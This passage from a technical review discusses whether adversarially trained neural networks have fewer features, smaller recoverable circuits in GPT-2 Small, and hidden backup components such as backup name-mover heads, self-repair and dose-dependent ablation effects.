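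The toy models had little room to show an expansion, because their data contained exactly 100 features and, when features were rare, a standard network already represented all or nearly all of them. An image classifier can learn new features, such as a second way to recognise a sleeve. The ImageNet result also fits the scarcity regime, since telling a thousand classes apart is hard for a network as small as ResNet-18. This reconciliation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error instead of F.

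The abundance regime complicates the explanation of why robust networks look more understandable, because networks gain features there. If having fewer features were the only reason, these networks should look less understandable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace obscure shortcuts with a richer set of features closer to those people use, or that it may make networks more understandable only under scarcity. They did not measure how understandable the networks were, so their results don't show which possibility is right.

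### Why robustness can require a larger model

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that resisting altered inputs can require a more complex classifier, even when a very simple one handles ordinary inputs well. In its first example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of many inputs matches it with a probability of 0.51. A simple classifier can add up the inputs and predict the sign of the total. With 40,000 inputs, the total averages 800 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 200, so the prediction is wrong about three times in 100,000.

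An adversary who can change each of the 40,000 inputs by 0.5 can shift their sum by 20,000 and reverse almost any answer. Nakkiran proves that no rule based on a weighted sum of the inputs can be reliably robust in this setting. But rounding each input to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely. This robust rule uses the same information as the simple sum and needs 40,000 extra rounding steps.

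The gap is far larger in Nakkiran's second example. The label is a function g of all the inputs but one, and the remaining input also encodes the label faintly. A standard classifier can use that input alone, but an adversary can erase the signal with a small change, so a robust classifier has to calculate g. Nakkiran chooses a g so hard that no algorithm can predict its value noticeably better than chance without taking exponential time.

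A milder version uses five-bit parity, the task on which Milano and colleagues evolved circuits. Suppose a sixth input is 0.1 when the answer is 1, and 0 otherwise. A standard classifier needs only that input. If an adversary can change every input by 0.1, the sixth input becomes useless, but the other five still round to the correct bits. A robust classifier must therefore compute parity from those five, which takes a circuit of about 12 gates. Both examples are artificial. They show that robustness can require complexity, but they don't show that it does for classifiers of photographs.

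Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general result. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. For n training examples with d dimensions each, and a model with p parameters, their law is that this constant must be at least about

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

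ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below that variance.

The law assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with its parameters and that the parameters are not astronomically large. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average for nearly all inputs, as happens for points on a high-dimensional sphere. Finally, it assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits some of it, so the law may not apply if engineers stop training before the model starts to fit the noise.

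The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips. Under isoperimetry, a function can be close to +1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share only if its Lipschitz constant L is large. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the labels. Fitting n examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all.

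Bubeck and Sellke guess that the 60,000 images in MNIST effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust network would need about one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about three million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust models of the time had. They call this comparison highly speculative, and uncertainty about the number of dimensions alone could change the estimates tenfold.

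Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, later removed the law's limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with units such as ReLUs, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. A two-layer ReLU network computes a surface made of flat pieces that meet at folds, and each unit can add one fold. In one version of Shmalo's theorem, the number of distinct folds replaces the number of units. Two units that fold the surface in the same place count only once, so adding duplicate units can't allow a smoother fit.

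Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extends the law to some inputs that do not satisfy isoperimetry, provided the model's size also meets a condition relative to the amount of data. The law gives a minimum size for robustness, but reaching that size does not guarantee it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed fragile however many parameters it had.

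### More parameters but fewer features

The law of robustness, which requires robust models to be large, is compatible with the toy models, in which robust models hold fewer features. Parameters are numbers that help to specify a network's calculations, and features are what those calculations represent. In the parity example, both classifiers need only one feature, the answer, but the standard classifier copies it from a faint input and the robust one has to compute it with a dozen gates. A network that replaced five faint shortcuts with one such calculation would have fewer features but more working parts.

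The toy models leave out the weights needed to build a feature, because each feature is already one of the 100 inputs. Representing a feature takes 20 weights, one for each hidden unit, and dropping it frees them. An image classifier has to build its features from pixels, and a robust "ear" feature may take many more weights to build than a fragile texture feature that correlates with ears.

More parameters need not make a model harder to explain, either. To show that their law is close to the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each one. It takes n(d + 1) parameters, or about 47 million for the full 784-pixel MNIST images. Yet it follows a simple rule. It finds the stored example close to the input and returns that example's label at a strength that fades with distance. Trained networks are unlikely to be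 this simple, but such simplicity would be consistent with the law.

Experiments by Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust models with more parameters may not usually have fewer features. When they widened a network, the effect of adversarial training shifted towards more features. Engineers who enlarge a model to make it robust, as the law recommends, may therefore also move it from scarcity to abundance. An auditor would then have more features to examine, though they might be easier to recognise. None of these studies measured how many parts it takes to compute a feature or carry out a behaviour. Measuring that requires comparing circuits directly, as researchers have done in the language model GPT-2.

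## Does training against altered inputs make circuits harder to recover?

The best available evidence suggests that adversarial training makes circuits easier to recover, at least when the recovered circuit has to reproduce nearly all of a behaviour. This evidence comes from Elimadi (2026), *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, which trained standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and compared their circuits. Either result was plausible beforehand, because adversarial training might untangle features that interfere with one another or add redundant paths that an investigator would have to trace.

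### Seven models from one checkpoint

Elimadi started from the published weights and trained seven copies on a billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The standard model learned only to predict the next token, while the other six also learned to predict it under attack. All seven saw the same text in the same order, so extra training alone can't explain a difference between them.

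The attack leaves the words unchanged. Instead it shifts each token's embedding, which in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, in ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each token's shift can be at most 5, 7.5 or 10 per cent of the average embedding's length. The robust models minimise

(1 − α) · L(clean) + α · L(attacked),

where L is the prediction error and α is 0.2 or 0.5. Three attack sizes and two values of α give six models.

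Each robust model then had to pass two checks. It had to get at least 85 per cent of the main task right, and all seven models scored between 99.4 and 99.6 per cent. Its losses under a one-step attack and a ten-step attack also had to differ by no more than 0.1, because a network can learn to resist a weak attack without resisting a stronger one. A model that Elimadi had earlier trained against the one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step version.

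Four of the six models passed, and the main comparison uses the most robust of them. The ten-step attack cut the typical probability assigned to the correct next token by a factor of about five in the standard model and 1.4 in this robust model.

### How to recover a circuit

The main task was indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2023. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Its score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities, and a difference of 3 makes "Anna" about 20 times as likely as "Tom". Each prompt has a corrupted version that swaps the two names, so "Tom" becomes the right answer.

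Elimadi treated the model as a graph whose main nodes are 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 blocks of ordinary units, one per layer. Each of the graph's 32,491 edges carries one node's output to a later node. An exact test of an edge would replace its value on the normal prompt with its value on the corrupted prompt and measure the change in the score, but testing every edge this way is slow.

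Edge attribution patching estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score responds to that edge. If an edge carries 5 on the normal prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Scoring every edge takes only two forward runs of the model and one backward run (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). The estimate is poor if the gradient changes between the two prompts, so Elimadi used a variant that averages the gradient over five intermediate steps.

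The candidate circuit consists of the k edges with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. These edges carry their normal values, and all the others carry corrupted ones. Its faithfulness is

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(normal) − Y(corrupted)],

where Y is the average score. Suppose that the whole model scores 3 on normal prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scores 2.4 then has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9. A circuit with no preference between the names scores 0 and has a faithfulness of 0.5, so even 70 per cent faithfulness means a preference of only 1.2, less than half the model's own.

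### Fewer features, and smaller circuits at high faithfulness

The robust model used fewer features on the task. Elimadi fitted sparse autoencoders of the same size to one layer of each model and counted the features that were active at the names or the final word. The robust model had 1,196, which is 26 per cent fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Accounting for 90 per cent of the features' total estimated effect took 276 features in the robust model and 343 in the standard one. These are similar shares of each model's active features (23 and 21 per cent), so the effect was not concentrated in a smaller share of the robust model's features.

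The circuit results depended on the level of faithfulness required. Elimadi used 200 prompts to test circuits, each roughly twice the size of the last. The table gives the smallest tested number of edges that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard | Most robust | Three other robust models that passed both checks | Two robust models that failed the attack check | Standard, second corpus | Robust, second corpus |
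|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

At 90 per cent, the most robust model needed a quarter as many edges as the standard one, and an eighth as many at 95 per cent. All the other robust models also needed fewer edges than the standard model at these levels. The same was true of a second pair of models, which Elimadi trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text.

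The number of active features fell steadily as models became more robust, but circuit size did not fall steadily with it. The number of edges needed for 85 per cent faithfulness hardly changed. For 95 per cent faithfulness, the weakest adversarial training seemed to shrink the circuit as much as the strongest, though the tested circuit sizes are too far apart to reveal small differences.

### How firm is the difference?

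The fourfold and eightfold differences depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. This table gives the faithfulness of the main pair's circuits at each of the larger sizes.

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Most robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The faithfulness of the standard model's circuits rises by only 0.04 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. If its 2,000-edge circuit had been slightly more faithful, the difference in circuit size at 90 per cent faithfulness would have been twofold instead of fourfold.

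The robust model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000, before recovering to 0.98 at 8,000. Wu and colleagues, who saw much larger swings on single prompts, suggest judging each circuit pessimistically, by the worst result at that size or any larger one. On this measure, the robust model needs 8,000 edges for 95 per cent faithfulness and the standard model needs 16,000, so the difference shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The difference at 90 per cent faithfulness remains fourfold.

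The tie at 85 per cent seems real. Both models cross that level between 512 and 1,000 edges, and interpolating between the tested sizes puts both crossings near 900.

Elimadi also reports the area under each curve, which is larger for the standard model (0.87) than for the robust one (0.60), out of a maximum of about 10.4. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so almost half of it covers circuits of up to 128 edges, none of which comes close to reproducing the behaviour. From 1,000 edges upwards, the robust model has the larger area. The standard model's advantage still matters to an investigator who wants a rough sketch from a few hundred edges. In the earlier example, where the whole model has a preference of 3, the 512-edge circuit would have a preference of about 1.4 in the standard model and 0.7 in the robust one.

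Chance could also have affected these numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly recovered circuits from GPT-2 Small and two larger models, resampling the prompts each time. On average, two circuits for the same task in the same model shared only 56 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. Méloux et al. recommend at least 100 resamples, whereas Elimadi analysed each model once. A circuit's size may be more stable than its list of edges, but because the curve is so flat, small errors in faithfulness can move a crossing a long way.

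The strength sweep compares all six robust models with the same standard model, so it doesn't remove this uncertainty. The second corpus helps more because it has its own standard model. That model needed 8,000 edges for 95 per cent faithfulness, half as many as the first standard model, which gives some idea of how much standard models can differ. Recovering the circuit from the original checkpoint would add another control for little extra work.

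### Did the models do the task equally well?

Elimadi matched the models on accuracy, but equally accurate models can differ in how far they score the right name above the wrong one. One model could have an average logit difference of 4 and another of 2, and both could still be right 99 per cent of the time. Elimadi doesn't report the average logit difference for either model, so the two may have differed in this way.

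There is reason to suspect it wasn't. On a second task, Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The siege lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the other years. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and the score fell fairly steadily as robustness increased. Elimadi therefore doesn't treat this task as a fair comparison of circuits.

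A weaker behaviour could distort the comparison in either direction. Wu and colleagues found that circuits of a given size look less faithful on prompts where the model's behaviour is weak, because calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the strength of the behaviour. If the same applies when comparing models, a weaker preference would have made the robust model's circuits look larger and hidden part of its advantage. But the robust model might also have lost a supporting mechanism that made the standard model more confident, in which case it would need fewer edges because it did less.

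On the Greater-Than task, the robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95 per cent faithfulness and the standard model needed 8,000, but both first reached 90 per cent with 256. The robust model's advantage at 90 per cent on the study's other task therefore doesn't extend to Greater-Than, and its weaker behaviour on Greater-Than may explain its advantage at 95 per cent. Elimadi could test this without training new models by comparing the circuits on prompts where both models have the same logit difference.

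### What the comparison leaves out

Elimadi added adversarial training to a model that could already do the task, so the result concerns how such training changes an existing circuit. A network trained adversarially from the start might develop a different circuit. Elimadi tried training from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, but even the standard model chose the right name only 55.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

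The edges are also coarse, because each one links whole attention heads or blocks, and a block contains thousands of units. Adversarial training could simplify the connections between blocks while complicating the calculations inside them, and an edge count would show only the simplification. The circuits are too large to read. A thousand edges are 3 per cent of the graph, and the 16,000 required for 95 per cent faithfulness in the standard model are about half of it.

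It is also unclear why a robust model's circuit would be smaller. Wu and colleagues found that, on tasks including indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Elimadi's prompts mix several wordings. The robust model might need fewer edges because each wording has a smaller circuit, or because different wordings share more of their edges. More sharing would be especially useful to an auditor, who can't test every way of phrasing a request.

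A ranking by estimated effect doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit either. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the example of a circuit that computes A XOR B XOR B. Removing one copy of B gives the wrong answer, but removing both leaves A, which is the correct answer. A search that removes one part at a time would keep all three. They also found that, in image networks, a circuit found by a method that checks only a sample of inputs can stop agreeing with its network after tiny changes to the input. Researchers could test the GPT-2 circuits on attacked embeddings to see whether the robust model's circuit still explains what the model does under attack.

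### Does robust training add backup paths?

Elimadi's results are evidence against the version of this hypothesis in which adversarial training makes many parallel paths each carry some of the signal. A faithful circuit would then have to include most of those paths, so the robust model should have needed more edges than the standard model at 90 and 95 per cent, but it needed fewer. Instead, the standard model seems to spread the last tenth of the behaviour over thousands of weak connections.

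The results are much weaker evidence about dormant backups, which act only when another part fails. Such a part may have little effect on the score in an undamaged model, so edge attribution patching can rank it near the bottom. Elimadi looked for these backups with a separate method, conditional co-ablation, but the sets it recovered had only 10 to 14 nodes and were far from being faithful circuits in both models.

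### Evidence from image models

Elimadi's study appears to be the only one to compare circuit sizes in matched standard and robust models. Older studies of other kinds of network had somewhat similar results, but they concern how many inputs matter rather than how many internal parts do. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found that adversarial training concentrates a network's sensitivity on fewer inputs, especially for images. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) approximated networks' outputs using combinations of inputs that act together. For networks trained on two tabular datasets, the adversarially trained versions needed fewer combinations to be approximated equally well.

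*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) looked for sets of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantee a network's answer while the other pixels vary within a limit. For correctly classified handwritten digits, these sets averaged 128 pixels in an adversarially trained network and 177 in a standard one. The difference partly reflects robustness itself, because a network that resists small changes will keep the same answer while more pixels vary.

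Training on milder alterations seems to leave features much as they were. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained an image classifier further on blurred or noisy photographs. Training on the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 65 to 75 per cent. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active for a photograph with those active for its blurred copy. The two sets of features were about as similar after training as before. But blur is much milder than an attack designed to fool the network, and they did not recover circuits.

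The tools for a proper test now exist. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) recovered circuits in large image models with up to ten times fewer edges than earlier methods needed. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a fair comparison. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of an image model's weights, retrained it, and compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own models. The pruned models' circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the original's, but slightly more nodes. Retraining the original without pruning also enlarged its circuits a little, so comparing a retrained model with an untouched one would have been misleading. Elimadi's standard model provides the control needed to avoid this problem. Counting nodes as well as edges would show whether the robust model's circuits have fewer parts or only fewer connections.

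### Restricting connections directly

Adversarial training doesn't aim to make circuits smaller, unlike the training that gave OpenAI's weight-sparse language models their 16-fold smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers trained these models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

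The resulting circuits are small enough for a person to follow. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute this signal and cause errors, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

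Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also made predictions worse. Elimadi's robust models need about a dozen gradient calculations per training update instead of one, but no extra computation to run. They also perform worse on Greater-Than.

The 16-fold reduction can't be compared directly with Elimadi's fourfold and eightfold reductions, because an edge in the sparse models is a single weight, while an edge in Elimadi's graph carries hundreds of numbers between large components. Zhang's result also suggests caution about weight counts in any model that has few weights throughout.

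A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the OpenAI method searches for any set of nodes that performs the task, and the replication showed that it can find one even for a nonsensical task. When the "right" continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

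On another task, many of the recovered circuits worked on the kind of prompt used to find them but failed on a related kind that the full model usually got right. Edge attribution patching should be less prone to this, because it ranks edges by their estimated effect in the full model instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer. Elimadi's circuits could still be tested the same way, on wordings and names that were not used to select their edges.

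## Do trained networks hold hidden backups, and where do they come from?

Language models contain parts that contribute more to an answer when other parts are missing. These parts are the closest trained counterpart to the redundant gates in the evolved motion detectors, and they similarly complicate experiments that remove one part at a time. Researchers disagree about whether they are really backups. Training a network to cope with missing units makes it more redundant, but models trained without that pressure also compensate for damage.

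### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave an early example from the indirect object identification task. It traced GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The researchers knocked them out by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was right but kept the grammar. Other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, then began to copy the right name. The researchers also found two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit.

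In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. On their prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57 on average. The table shows how much this margin fell when they removed heads separately and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
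| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all three name movers reduces the margin by only 11 per cent, so an investigator could easily conclude that they hardly matter. Removing the backups as well reduces it by almost twice the sum of the separate reductions.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport a person plays.

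Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

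McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late blocks of ordinary units, which lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

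Only the first response resembles a backup. Suppose an early layer adds 1 to a logit and a later block reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has started doing what the early layer did.

### Incomplete and noisy repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that compensation also happens on ordinary text and when only one attention head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

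Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Ablating the same head could lower the logit by the head's full direct effect at one word and raise it above its original value at another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of these results.

One mechanism Rushing and Nanda found is layer normalisation, which requires no other head or unit to react to the ablation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor falls by 2 per cent, the new logit is 9.5/0.98, or about 9.69, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate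 that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

They also found individual units that suppress the right word less after the ablation than in the intact model. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 units in the last block often made up for a tenth or more of the ablated head's direct effect. In a small Pythia model where they checked this, the units responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

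### Removing the main parts first

A perfect backup has no effect in an intact model, so measuring its activity, gradient or ablation effect there may not distinguish it from an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests every part twice. The investigator chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and measures how much the output changes when each other head is removed from the intact model. The investigator then removes S and repeats the measurements with S still missing. Each head u receives the score

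E(u removed, S missing) − E(u removed, S present),

where E is the size of the change in the output. It is the variance of the logit changes across all possible next words, weighted by each word's original probability and averaged over prompts. If a model gives two names equal probability and removing a head lowers one name's logit by 1, E is 0.25. If both logits fall by 1, the probabilities don't change and E is 0. A head that is equally important in both states scores zero, and a backup scores well above zero.

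Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. They measured recovery as the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. The table's run counts exclude one shared run of the intact model.

| Method | State of the model | Runs needed | Recovery of the eight backups |
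|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 141 forward | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate | Intact | 12 forward, 12 backward | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Name movers missing | 142 forward | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 283 forward | 0.941 |
| Simple gradient estimate | Both, compared | About 2 forward, 2 backward | 0.911 |

Comparing the two states matters far more than how the effects are measured. The ranking also depends on which heads are removed. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, recovery averaged 0.40 across 16 such sets, worse than guessing.

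Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the method's top eight, and six in its top twenty. However, some of the other heads near the top also seem to compensate. After removing the name movers, the researchers held the method's top eight heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond. This took away a further 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

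The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with directly measured repair for four kinds of heads, using three kinds of prompt for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four main heads that continue a repeated sequence, as in the "Anna Smith" example, along with ten heads chosen by the method. This always did more damage than removing the same four heads along with ten random ones. But heads chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact model were, on average, equally damaging.

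### How large is an ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair comes from parts of the network that always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, whether or not the network is damaged. They say that when an ablation weakens the signal, these parts oppose it less, and researchers mistake this for repair.

To test this, they needed to vary the strength of a signal instead of simply deleting it. They used pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false version of it, and asked models which it was. Suppose that a unit's activation is a on the prompt being tested and a′ on the other prompt in the pair, with midpoint m. Overwriting the activation with the value v gives a dose of

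λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 makes the unit signal the opposite answer. For example, if the unit's activation is 6 for one answer and 2 for the other, overwriting the 6 with 4 is a dose of 0. Overwriting the 6 with 0, a common form of ablation, is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it instead of only removing it.

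Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer at each dose. They fitted the line

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes without the signal and γ is how strongly it responds. If γ is negative, they call the part a counterweight. In the language model Gemma, one such unit has an "own" value of −0.33 and a γ of −0.73 on true statements. It therefore contributes −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises by 0.73, although it responds to the signal in the same way throughout.

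The researchers tested four models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model, one or two units carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied how strongly they intervened on these units and measured 81 later parts whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "wrong". Of these, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted to the parts' contributions at three intervention strengths predicted their contributions at two intermediate strengths, typically to within 9 per cent of each part's range.

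Researchers varied the signal from two name movers in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was a negative name mover, whose γ was seven times the next largest.

These results support a graded response but don't show that it is exactly linear, and slightly curved lines predicted the intermediate doses better. Because the researchers fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, a part that switched on suddenly, but at a different dose for each prompt, could look gradual. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out parts that are inactive until an ablation switches them on.

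The dose also matters when measuring self-repair, because common ablations apply a different dose to every prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the effect of overwriting two name movers with their average outputs, the dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of pairs for one and 8 per cent for the other. Replacing an activation with one from a random prompt on the same task has a roughly equal chance of causing no change or a complete reversal. These differences in dose could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

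### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that an ablation activates, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe a steady response that was there all along. Some of Gong and colleagues' own measurements fit the second description better. When they weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, the average loss from also removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These steps are almost equal, with no sign of a switch. (As an average over eight heads, this could also hide sudden changes in individual ones.)

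The documented backups were also partly active before the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues found that together they directly added 0.57 to the margin before the removal and 1.68 afterwards. The other 133 heads together went from lowering the margin by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39. The documented backups therefore supplied about half of the compensation from attention heads. Much of the other half may have come from heads that suppressed the margin less, since the strongest counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues found was a negative name mover.

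The dose argument explains that second half well. It changes less about the first, because the backup name movers support the right answer in the intact model and support it more when the name movers are missing, which is a kind of backup even if the response is proportional. Removing both groups also causes a large extra loss, whatever the shape of the response.

The two papers disagree most directly about the seventh head in GPT-2 Small's eleventh layer. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a γ of only −0.012 for it, too small to distinguish from zero. Gong and colleagues removed one more name mover, but it is in the same layer as the disputed head and so cannot affect its input. The results more likely differ because Gong and colleagues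 set outputs to zero and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues used doses and measured its total effect. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten later heads responded measurably when they used a different reference for the same experiment.

Estimates of the role of normalisation vary too. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation divisor fixed, the backups' scores fell by about 20 per cent. The type of intervention may explain much of this variation, because changing one or two units alters the size of the residual stream much less than removing whole heads does.

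### Does dropout create backups?

Dropout is a training method that directly rewards tolerance of missing units. At each step, it switches off a random selection of units and scales up the rest to keep the average output the same. Suppose a network should output 1 and each unit is off half the time. If a single unit produces the whole output, the result is either 0 or 2, and the mean squared error is 1. If four units each supply a quarter, the error falls to 0.25. In the earlier example with noise of a fixed size on every weight, using four units instead of one brought no benefit. Dropout therefore favors spreading a function over several parts much more clearly than that noise does.

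Dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers. They report that Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout could still affect self-repair, but testing this requires comparing otherwise similar networks trained with and without it.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units either to copy one of two inputs or to compute their XOR. They used dropout rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50 per cent, and measured redundancy as the information that several units each carry separately. Higher dropout rates increased redundancy on both tasks, and the networks survived the removal of more units. With dropout,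 copying networks could lose more than half their units before performance suffered. XOR networks remained vulnerable to losing units whose information was useful only in combination with other units, a fragility similar to that of the encrypted memory in evolved Markov brains.

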